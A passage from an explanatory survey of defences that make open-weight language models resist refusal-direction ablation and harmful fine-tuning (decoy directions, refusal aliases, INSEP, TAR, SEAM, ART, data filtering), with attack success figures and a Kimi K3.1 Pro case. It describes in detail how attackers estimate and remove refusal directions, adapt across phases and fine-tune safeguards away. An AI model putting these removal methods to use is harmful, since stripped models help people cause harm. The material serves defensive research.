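- Suppose that every harmful prompt gives (3, 4). The difference in means points along (0.6, 0.8), and removing that direction turns (3, 4) into (0, 0). Both pathways fail at once, although they are at right angles and each was enough for refusal.
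- Now suppose that half of the harmful prompts give (5, 2) and the other half give (1, 6). The average is still (3, 4), so the attacker removes the same direction. This leaves (2.24, −1.68) for the first half and (−2.24, 1.68) for the second. One number is still above 1 in each case, and the model keeps refusing.

In both cases the model can lose either pathway and still refuse. The redundancy survives the attack only in the second case, because the balance between the pathways varies from prompt to prompt. Even there, the attacker could recover both directions from the same set of activations by using their variation as well as their average, which would take hardly any more effort. A developer could try to prevent this by corrupting the attacker's estimate of the directions, for example with decoys.

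Redundancy may also make the search harder in a way not included in this calculation. In an ordinary model, an attacker can tell that a direction matters because removing it reduces refusals. If any one of ten pathways is enough to cause refusal, the attacker sees no change until all ten are removed. The attacker can still learn something by adding directions, since several of the directions in Llama 3 8B caused refusals when added, but others had little effect.

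Still, $50 would deter few people, so redundancy is more likely to matter if it forces attackers to damage the model or requires them to have more skill. Redundancy also can't raise the cost of tampering above that of the cheapest other attack. If fine-tuning the model on harmful examples costs $20, adding an eleventh refusal pathway doesn't make tampering more expensive.

Fine-tuning may be that easier attack. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned seven defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. Afterward, all seven had harm scores within 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.727, and four scored higher, including ReFAT at 0.769. The test covered only one small model, and none of the seven versions used fail-closed alignment, so the redundancy that method adds might do better.

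### What redundancy costs the developer

Fail-closed alignment requires fairly little computation and data. Each weight update takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 11 times as much for latent adversarial training. Each of the ten rounds uses roughly 10,000 examples. In Gemma 2 2B, training on a quarter of the data still reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks from 40.9% to 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the full set.

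Testing took far more computation than training. Coalson and Hong estimate that the whole project used about 5,200 hours of GPU time. Training models took about 6% of this (some 310 hours), and constructing jailbreaks took 80%. A developer who wanted to test against adaptive attackers would need to repeat much of that work for each new version of a model.

Over-refusal can be a larger drawback. If any one pathway can trigger a refusal, each added pathway can also cause mistaken refusals. Suppose each pathway wrongly triggers a refusal on 1% of harmless requests. If these errors are independent, a model with ten pathways refuses 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of harmless requests. If all ten pathways err on the same requests, the rate stays at 1%.

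The effect of fail-closed alignment on compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous varied widely between models. Compliance fell from 98% to 92% in Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 76% in Gemma 2 9B and from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B, but rose from 94% to 96% in Qwen 2.5 14B. The test had only 50 prompts, drawn from the same benchmark as 200 of the training prompts, so over-refusal could be worse on less familiar requests.

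Some of the training's side effects may be avoidable. When Coalson and Hong trained Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, its average compliance on harmless requests was 94.4%, compared with 86.1% when they changed all the weights, and its robustness was almost the same. They suggest that limiting how much the training can change the model may reduce the side effects.

Redundancy could also make legitimate repairs harder. Wang, Hu and colleagues reduced over-refusal by removing a single false-refusal direction. If several pathways cause the same mistaken refusal, removing one would no longer fix it, just as removing one no longer helps an attacker. Nobody seems to have tested this on a model trained for redundancy. The original developer could retrain a version from before the hardening with better examples. People who adapt the released model usually won't have that version, so they would face the same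 defences as an attacker.

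## Hiding or blurring the target

A developer can also leave the refusal direction as it is and try to stop attackers from finding it. Ablation needs an estimate of this direction, and in 2026 several groups published defences that corrupt the estimate.

Moving refusal to another direction gives little protection, because the attacker can measure the new direction. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) rotated the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B by 60 degrees. An attacker who recalculated the difference in means on the altered model still got answers to 68% of harmful requests, compared with about 80% on the original. Their main method, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), instead adds a second, stronger signal for the attacker to find.

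### How a decoy works

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each one computes a number from the residual stream, multiplies its fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. DDO takes over neurons with short output vectors, since losing their original function is likely to hurt the model's performance least. The main version uses one neuron in each of several layers.

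The altered neuron measures a, how far the activation extends along the refusal direction, and then writes along a decoy direction u at right angles to refusal:

decoy = s β a² σ(βa) u

The constants s and β set the strength. The factor σ(βa) is close to 0 when a is well below zero and close to 1 when a is well above zero, so the neuron writes a lot on harmful prompts and little on most others.

Suppose harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 3 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 12 at right angles to it. The difference in means is then (3, 12), with a length of about 12.4. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 3/12.4, or about 0.24, compared with 1 without the decoy, so an attacker who removes the difference-in-means direction mostly removes the decoy.

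More data doesn't correct this error, because the decoy shifts the average itself. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the attacker's sample from 32 to 1,024 prompts of each kind, the attack success rate stayed between 6% and 12%.

### The overlap bound

An attacker may remove several directions at once. Let the columns of a matrix C be differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and suppose the attacker removes the k strongest directions in C. Muhamed and colleagues split C into the decoy signal and everything else. If the decoys are exactly at right angles to refusal, then

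overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

Here σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy direction, ρ is the strength of everything else, and ρ_R is the strength of the part of that remainder along refusal. The bound applies only when σ_k is greater than ρ. In the example, σ₁ is 12 and both ρ and ρ_R are 3, so the overlap is at most 3/9, or 0.33. The actual overlap was 0.24.

The bound depends on the weakest of the k decoys. Once the attacker has removed the stronger ones, the next removal takes whatever signal is now strongest, and the developer wants that to be another decoy. If the squares of the decoy strengths can add up to at most B², then

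σ_k ≤ B/√k

with equality when k decoys are equally strong. Making one decoy stronger than the rest leaves less for the weakest.

Suppose B is 24 and the other numbers stay the same:

- A single decoy of strength 24 limits the overlap to 3/21, or 0.14, if the attacker removes one direction. An attacker who removes two takes the decoy first and refusal second.
- Four decoys of strength 12 use the same total, since 4 × 12² = 24². The limit is 0.33 for attacks that remove up to four directions.
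- Sixteen decoys of strength 6 give a limit of 3/3, or 1, which is no protection at all.

So the developer has to guess how many directions the attacker will remove.

Making the decoys equally strong is also hard in practice. If several neurons read the same number, their outputs rise and fall together and act as one decoy. Muhamed and colleagues therefore made the neurons read slightly different directions. With four such neurons, the strengths of the decoy directions were still very uneven, at 82.6, 5.6, 1.6 and 1.2.

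Increasing the number of readers from one to four raised the success rate of removing one direction from 10% to 27% and lowered that of removing 16 directions from 5% to 2%. This fits the theory, but the second difference is small. In a separate test of DDO on the same model, removing 16 directions succeeded 39% of the time. Removing 32 succeeded 79% of the time, about as often as with no defence.

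A small overlap also doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. If every harmful prompt gave (3, 12) and every harmless one gave (0, 0), removing the estimated direction would turn (3, 12) into (0, 0). The direction points only slightly towards refusal, but the decoy is so large that removing the direction removes the whole refusal component too. Refusal survives only on prompts that differ from the average the attacker measured. A prompt that gave (3, 3) would keep about 2.1 of its 3 units of refusal.

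That may be why random decoys at right angles to refusal gave little protection: attacks still succeeded 72.3% of the time. DDO instead trains its decoys against a simulated attack, choosing directions that leave the model's output as unchanged as possible after ablation. This training lowered the attack success rate to 1.8%, so the bound explains only part of the result.

### Results on Llama 3 8B

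Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with defences that retrain the model. Two of these, RepBend and Circuit Breakers, change how a model represents harmful content. Another, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction during training, as described in the previous section. The automated search tries 200 combinations of weight edits and returns the one that works best.

The adaptive attacker works in up to eight phases and can stop after any of them. In each phase, they estimate a new direction while all the earlier removals are active, then remove it together with all the earlier directions. The last column gives the conversation quality, from 1 to 10, at the phase with the highest attack success.

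| Defence | Standard removal: success (%) | Automated search: success (%) | Adaptive attack: highest success (%) | Quality at that phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 73 | 7.47 |
| DDO, one reader | 1.8 | 18.0 | not reported | not reported |
| DDO, eight readers | 0.1 | 22.7 | 65 | 6.17 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 6.62 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 7.11 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 3.46 |

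The first two columns average the verdicts of three judges, while the adaptive column uses one, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

DDO is very effective against the standard attack, and it also kept the attack's success rate at or below 8% in models from five other families. It modestly reduced performance in ordinary use. In the one-reader version of Llama 3 8B, the MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 66.8, and full compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 94.8% to 91.6%.

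No defence in the table did well against the adaptive attacker. With DDO, the attacker's success rate was 0%, 10%, 28% and 29% in the first four phases, then jumped to 65% in the fifth. On the undefended model, it reached 73% in a single phase. A phase takes about two minutes on one GPU, so DDO meant the attacker needed roughly ten minutes instead of two. The attack also lowered the DDO model's quality from 7.67 to 6.17, compared with a loss of 0.4 points on the undefended model.

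The strongest argument for DDO is its speed. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, while the trained defences take one to 15 hours. Muhamed and colleagues made 30 tuning runs for each of their main models, which would take about an hour per model, so a developer could repeat the process for every release.

### Aliases and bait

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a method that disguises the refusal signal rather than drowning it out. The method edits the matrices that write refusal to the residual stream so they write small random vectors, called aliases, instead. It then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so they respond to an alias roughly as they did to the original signal. An alias is still a direction, but because it is small, it should contribute little to the difference in means.

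Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse. In Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. In Gemma 2 9B, the defence raised the score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3, still well below the unattacked model's 7.1. It also lowered Gemma's score on school mathematics from 56% to 34%. Truong tested only one kind of attack, and notes that iterative searches or nonlinear methods might get past the aliases.

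*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defence that corrupts the stream at one layer and repairs it at the next. An attacker who reads the stream between the two gets a false signal, while later layers receive something close to the original. The training covers odd and even layers in turn, so that false signals appear throughout a band of layers. In four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, an automated search for weight edits that kept ordinary behaviour nearly unchanged could lower the average refusal rate to 16% without the defence, but only to 72% with it.

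### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

Brugere and colleagues take a different approach with INSEP. Instead of adding a false signal, they train the model so that harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the direction an attacker would estimate. For each prompt, let p be how far its activation extends along the difference-in-means direction. The separability at a given layer is

separability = (mean p on harmful prompts − mean p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

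If the means are 6 and 2 and each variance is 1, the separability is 16/2 = 8. If training brings the means to 4.2 and 4.0, it falls to 0.04/2 = 0.02. Doubling every activation would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by four, so the model can't lower the separability just by shrinking its activations.

At each training step, an algorithm picks out the prompts that are easiest to separate. INSEP re-estimates the direction from these prompts and trains a low-rank change to the weights to make the prompts harder to separate. Other parts of the objective train the model to keep its original refusals to harmful prompts and its original answers to harmless ones, and to refuse even when an attacker has prefilled the start of an agreeable reply.

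The table shows average harm in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Abliteration-resistant tuning, which simulates the edit during training, scored best of the six published defences on this model, by the study's composite measure.

| Defence | One direction removed | Several directions removed | Automated search | Prefilling | Coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 99.0 |
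| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 100.0 |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 0.160 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 97.8 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 53.8 |

In a fifth attack, a variant of removing one direction, INSEP lowered harm from 0.576 to 0.056. Refusal aliases did better than INSEP on most of the attacks, but nearly half of that model's answers were incoherent. Much of its apparent safety therefore came from damage to the model. Brugere and colleagues used the default settings for refusal aliases, whereas Truong had tuned them for each model, so a tuned version might do less damage.

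INSEP's training on refusals, ordinary answers and prefilled openings seems to provide a good deal of its protection even without blurring the direction. When Brugere and colleagues dropped both the separability objective and the selection of easily separated prompts, harm after removing one direction was 0.430, about half the undefended figure.

### Where refusal goes

The model can still tell harmful and harmless prompts apart because they overlap only along the estimated direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues measured how often a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one. This rate fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, about chance, along the difference in means, but it was still 99.9% along a direction that takes the spread of the activations into account.

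For example, suppose the averages of the two kinds of prompt differ by 0.1 along some direction, but each kind varies by only 0.01 around its average. A classifier could use that direction to separate them almost perfectly, but the difference in means would barely reflect it, because 0.1 is tiny next to the variation along other directions.

An attacker could try removing this better separator instead. In the undefended model, that raised harm to 0.395, compared with 0.540 from removing the difference in means. In the INSEP model, harm was 0.036, about the same as with the usual attack. Brugere and colleagues note that this direction already separates the prompts at the first layer of the untrained model, and infer that it tracks what a prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse, but they don't identify what now represents that decision.

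INSEP somewhat resists attackers who change how they search for the direction. When the attacker estimated the direction from a different collection of prompts, harm was 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. Searching over several token positions as well as layers raised the worst-case harm to 0.328. Training INSEP on the last five positions lowered this to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

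### Is this security by obscurity?

One objection is that these defences work only until attackers learn about them. Cryptographers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. An open-weight model has no secret key, since the attacker has every weight.

Muhamed and colleagues reply that their attacker knows about DDO and can adapt to it. They tested attackers who tried to find the altered neurons and switch them off before removing refusal. The neurons are hard to find because they respond to the true refusal direction, and the attacker has only a corrupted estimate of it. The best attack succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 80% for ablation on the undefended model. However, the altered neurons have an unusual statistical signature. Muhamed and colleagues describe how to disguise it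 but did not do so in the models they tested.

So DDO doesn't rely on secrecy alone, but the adaptive attack shows that its protection depends heavily on the attacker making only one estimate. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites the 65% figure as a limit of DDO and argues that evaluations are misleading unless they derive a new attack from the defended model. Its own defence assumes that the attacker will remove refusal, and changes the content the model then produces. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) applies the same standard to jailbreaks, noting that defences that did well on fixed benchmarks have failed once attackers could adapt.

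A better estimator also has to be written only once. The adaptive attack is an automatic loop that needs no expertise, so if someone packaged it as a tool, most of the extra search would take later attackers a few minutes of machine time. The loss of quality is harder to avoid, since each attacker gets the damaged model. Redundant refusal has an advantage over a decoy, at least in principle, because an attacker who finds one pathway still has to deal with the others, while finding the real direction may be enough to defeat a decoy. A developer could try to combine the two, but Muhamed and colleagues did not test DDO on a model trained with fail-closed alignment.

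INSEP is less open to the charge of obscurity because it weakens the signal itself, and the attackers in its tests estimated their directions on the defended model. But Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses an optimiser to find a new direction on the defended model. This gap is serious because the optimiser of Wollschläger and colleagues selects a direction by its effect on the model's answers, so it doesn't need harmful and harmless prompts to have different averages. That optimiser found a partly effective direction even against fail-closed alignment. Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes attacks based on estimation harder and offers no guarantee against every attacker.

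A bigger problem for these methods is that an attacker may have the original weights. DDO's threat model excludes attackers who have the undefended model, and Truong says that anyone with the original can ignore the aliases and attack that version instead. Developers would therefore have to apply such a defence before the first release. Muhamed and colleagues also suggest that hosting platforms could apply DDO to models uploaded by others. That would protect users who download the hardened copy against some later tampering, but it would do little to stop an attacker if the original is already public, as it is for every model in these experiments.

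DDO's threat model also excludes gradient-based fine-tuning, which Brugere and colleagues left out of their main comparison. INSEP was among the seven defences that made little difference in their small fine-tuning test. Fine-tuning doesn't use an estimate of the refusal direction, so it isn't affected when a decoy or a blurred signal makes that estimate wrong.

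## Defences against fine-tuning that a simpler edit defeats

Fine-tuning seems to get past many of the defences described so far, so other researchers have tried to make open-weight models resist it. But an attacker can still choose refusal ablation instead if that takes less effort.

### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Each round of further training then has four steps:

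1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would. These simulated attacks lasted 64 steps.
2. Measure how well the safeguard still works in the attacked copy.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make the safeguard work better, and apply that change to the original weights.
4. Train the original on harmless text as well, and keep its residual stream close to what it was before.

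The third step is an approximation. If the original weights are θ and the attack adds δ, the attacked weights are θ + δ. Changing θ would also change δ, because the attack would start from a different place, and an exact calculation would have to follow that effect through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR treats δ as fixed, which makes the calculation feasible.

The choice of measure in the second step mattered a great deal. An earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's loss (the error that fine-tuning reduces). When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a very large loss in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over the possible next words, which eventually hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

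In most of their tests, they tried to stop Llama 3 8B from answering multiple-choice questions that stand in for expert knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No defence (%) | Best other defence, after attack (%) | TAR, before attack (%) | TAR, after attack (%) |
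|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR did far better than the alternatives, but it lowered scores on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average. Averaging the results across attacks overstates how well it protects a model, since an attacker would keep the one attack that worked best. TAR was less reliable against low-rank fine-tuning and some attacks whose settings differed from the simulated ones.

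The results for refusal were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. So the claim that TAR withstands hundreds of steps of fine-tuning rests mainly on the knowledge tests. Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering as any direct change to the weights, but they tested only fine-tuning.

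### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a defence that lets the attacker train the model but is meant to make the training ruin it.

Fine-tuning works by following a gradient, which is the direction in the space of weights along which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Let h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A harmful step of size η changes the ordinary loss by about

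−η (h · b)

Suppose the gradients h and b have lengths 2 and 3, and η is 0.1. If their cosine similarity is 0.2, their dot product is 1.2 and the ordinary loss falls by 0.12, so the attacker's training slightly improves the model. If their cosine similarity is −0.5, the dot product is −3 and the ordinary loss rises by 0.3, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

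SEAM trains the model to lower this cosine similarity. An exact calculation needs second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at slightly different weights. It also makes harmful answers very unlikely to begin with, so the attacker needs more steps, and each one does more damage. A third part of the objective trains the model on refusals. Without it, the model's general performance fell close to guessing before any attack.

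SEAM only slightly reduced Llama 2 7B's performance in ordinary use, lowering its average score on four general tests from 51.6 to 50.8. To test whether the protection extended to new kinds of harm, Wang, Zhu and Wang trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful request and then fine-tuned the model on the others. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 77.5. The SEAM model's harmfulness score went to zero, but its general score also fell to 26.6, which would leave the attacker with nothing useful.

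The weakest attack on new categories gave the SEAM model a harmfulness score of 11.7 and left its general score at 49.7. Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score passes 10 while its general score stays above 30. They report that no attack in their main set achieved this, but this one narrowly did. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model's harmfulness score was 27.1. The trap seems to trigger only when the attack is fairly aggressive.

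Wang, Zhu and Wang also tested an attacker who hides harmful examples among ordinary ones. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, harmfulness reached 76.6 in the undefended model and 9.5 in the SEAM model. They leave open whether an attacker could teach the model a particular harmful task while deliberately preserving its abilities, and whether SEAM works on very large models.

### What later tests found

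These defences have not held up well when other researchers tested them. Qi and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence meant to turn a model's representations of harmful content into noise. They found that small changes to the original evaluations could make the defences appear drastically less effective. They recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models that they have examined thoroughly.

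This could happen with TAR because the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and the attacker can then use a different one. One response is TamperBench's search over many settings for each attack.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) retrained both defences on Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned the resulting models on data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. The attack succeeded on 76.6% of harmful requests with no defence, 50.4% with TAR and 73.4% with SEAM, which had lost almost all of its protection.

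That is far from the original SEAM results, though the comparison may be somewhat unfair. Wang, Zhu and Wang drew their defensive training data and their attack data from the same collection of harmful requests, though they used different examples. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on another collection, and used a different model and judge. But a developer can't know which data an attacker will use, so a defence that depends on a close match to that data would be of little practical use.

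### Removing refusal from the defended models

Kuo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an attacker would need to fine-tune these models at all. They estimated refusal directions from each defended model and removed them from the weights, one layer at a time. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, before and after the edit.

| Requests | No defence: before (%) | No defence: after (%) | SEAM: before (%) | SEAM: after (%) | TAR: before (%) | TAR: after (%) |
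|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 | 85 | 2 | 73 | 5 | 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 | 97 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 | 97 | 1 | 93 | 29 | 33 |

A request counts as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked on it, so no single edited model would do this well. Even so, SEAM offers very little protection. Its trap depends on someone following the harmful gradient, which refusal ablation doesn't use. When the researchers applied one edit to every input, the SEAM model did not self-destruct. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 63.0 to 61.5.

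TAR looks much better, at least on BeaverTails, but there are several reasons to doubt the 26% success rate for ablation. When Kuo and colleagues reran ablation with a different judge and a different selection of BeaverTails requests, it succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, compared with 98% against SEAM and 99% with no defence. In their results by attack budget, the full search succeeded against TAR 77% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 33% in the table. On a small Gemma 3 model, ablation succeeded against TAR 76% of the time.

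TAR also damaged the model. The defended Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.4 on MMLU before any attack, compared with 68.0 for the original. An attacker who broke the defence would get a considerably weaker model, which is of some benefit to the defender, but honest users would get a weaker model too. Kuo and colleagues simulated shorter attacks during training than the original TAR experiments did, so their version may not be the best available.

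Ablation alone succeeded on 41% of requests against SEAM in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and prefilling the start of the answer as well raised this to 80%. Adding prefilling made little difference in the 8-billion-parameter model, where ablation alone accounted for most of the combined attack's success.

Kuo and colleagues argue that pretraining has already taught these models a lot of harmful material, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples often just removes the refusals that cover it up. Ablation can do the same with no training. Their explanation fits the evidence well, because both defences obstruct the route that fine-tuning takes through weight space but leave the model with a refusal mechanism that an attacker can estimate and delete.

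### Abliteration-resistant tuning

As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which is based on TAR's idea of simulating the attack during training. ART estimates a refusal direction at each layer and finds the layer where removing the direction makes harmful answers most likely. It applies that edit to a copy of the model, calculates how to make harmful answers less likely in the copy, and makes the corresponding change to the original weights. It also trains the unedited model on harmless examples.

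In the small Gemma 3 model, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% on its own, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from zero to 11% with ART alone, but fell from 13.5% to 5% when ART was added to TAR.

Kuo and colleagues compared fine-tuning and ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, using the second judge. An attacker who can do either will choose the method with the larger number in each row.

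| Defence | Fine-tuning: success (%) | Refusal ablation: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

TAR cut the success rate of fine-tuning by about 26 points, but the success rate of the attacker's better option fell by only 16 points, from 99% to 83%, because the attacker could still use ablation. ART cut the success rate of ablation by 34 points, which left fine-tuning as the better option, at 76.8%. Combining the two defences lowered the better option's success rate to 67%. This is real progress, but the attacker still gets answers to two thirds of harmful requests. The fine-tuning attack was also fairly mild, using mostly harmless examples.

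### Whether redundancy would survive fine-tuning

The same question can be asked of fail-closed alignment, for which Coalson and Hong reported no tests of harmful fine-tuning.

The closest evidence on redundancy is discouraging. ART made ablation harder but did not change how well fine-tuning worked. This isn't a direct test of redundancy, though, because nobody has shown that ART creates several independent pathways. ReFAT also did not help in a small fine-tuning test by Brugere and colleagues.

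There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because training can weaken a model's refusal pathways while barely changing how often it refuses. Suppose that each of ten independent pathways has a 90% chance of triggering a refusal. The model complies only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If training lowers each pathway's chance to 50%, the model complies with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An attacker who only counted refusals would think the training had had no effect.

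But fine-tuning works by reducing the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted answer. If compliance is the wanted answer, the loss starts at 23.0 and falls to 6.9. Fine-tuning can therefore make steady progress long before the model's behaviour changes, and it weakens all ten pathways at once without anyone having to find them. Redundancy could still mean more training steps, and perhaps more damage along the way. Extra steps take little compute, however, so any deterrence would have to come mostly from the damage.

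Real pathways are unlikely to be independent, and fine-tuning may not dismantle them. It might instead write a stronger signal over them, as a ROME edit does with a fact, or build a new route around the old mechanism, as Wei and colleagues suspected when freezing safety weights failed to help. Either possibility would weaken the case for redundancy as a defence. A straightforward experiment would be to fine-tune a fail-closed model and an ordinary one on the same harmful data, then compare how many steps each withstands and how much ability each has left.

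### Removing the knowledge instead

All of these attacks on refusal help an attacker only if the model can already provide dangerous information. If training did not give it that ability, deleting the refusal direction makes it comply with dangerous requests but doesn't make its answers useful. The attacker then has to train the model further, which takes suitable data as well as computing time.

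In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps. Defences added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

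This protection is much stronger than that of the other defences in this section. TAR's tests mostly stopped at 500 steps, and ordinary refusal training can fail after a few dozen examples. This protection also doesn't depend on how compactly the model represents refusal, because a projection would have nothing to uncover.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, can provide some of the missing knowledge. A developer has to decide what to filter out before pretraining, and can't apply that decision to a finished model without pretraining again. Filtering also does nothing to prevent harassment or fraud, which require no rare knowledge.

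What a released model can do once its safeguards are removed matters more than how well it refuses requests beforehand. Yet *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively testing what their models can do without safeguards.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a version of this on a much larger model in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, while keeping general coding skills.

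Moonshot could measure the effect because it also had a similar version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. The released model therefore gained 47.7 points over K3 instead of 57.2, so removing the data reduced the improvement by only about a sixth.

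One likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program, find its bugs and work through a long task has most of the skills it needs to exploit those bugs. The biological knowledge studied in *Deep Ignorance* is probably easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

The timing of the cuts may also have mattered. Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. If so, the cuts presumably did not remove what K3 had already learned about hacking from its pretraining data. A fairer test of filtering would have trained a model from scratch, which would have been far more expensive.

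Moonshot's stated aim was also modest: to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count it succeeded, because a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek had already scored 85.7% on the same test, between the scores of Moonshot's two versions. But the level was already high. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that on three new simulated networks Moonshot's model matched one that Anthropic had released in June, and called it the first open-weight model to reach that level.

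Moonshot also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI found those refusals easy to bypass without editing the model. Anyone who bypasses them has a model that solves about 90% as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks as the version the company chose not to release.

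## Whether newer models are harder to edit

The defences described so far are deliberate, but ordinary safety training has also changed since 2024 and might have spread refusal out unintentionally. The developer of one public refusal-removal tool, who was introducing an alternative method, reports that removing a direction works on older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Richard Young tested this claim independently in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and found that only some newer models resisted more than their predecessors. Even the clearest case of resistance doesn't show that refusal is now encoded redundantly.

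### Five pairs of releases

Young compared an older and a newer model from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small), plus a second pair of smaller Qwen models. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

Most of the edits removed one or more estimated refusal directions. The exception, arbitrary-rank ablation, uses an optimiser to change the weights so that harmful prompts produce internal outputs like those of harmless prompts, while the outputs for harmless prompts stay about the same. It doesn't estimate a direction, and in principle it can remove refusal even if refusal uses many directions.

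For each model and method, an automated search tried 100 versions of the edit. Among those with a first-token drift of at most 0.1, Young kept the version with the fewest refusals on a development set. This drift measures how much an edit changes the probabilities of the first token in replies to harmless prompts. If a model was equally likely to begin with either of two tokens, and the edit changed their probabilities to 70% and 30%, the drift would be between 0.08 and 0.09, just within the limit.

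Each edited model then answered 972 harmful prompts, nearly all of which had not been used in the search. Of these, 772 came from public test sets, and Young compiled the other 200, which were requests for malicious code. WildGuard, an automatic judge, classified each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused by the older and then the newer model of each pair, with results averaged across the direction-based methods.

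| Pair | Before editing (%) | After direction-based removal (%) | After optimisation-based removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8 → 89.9 | 31.3 → 42.1 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
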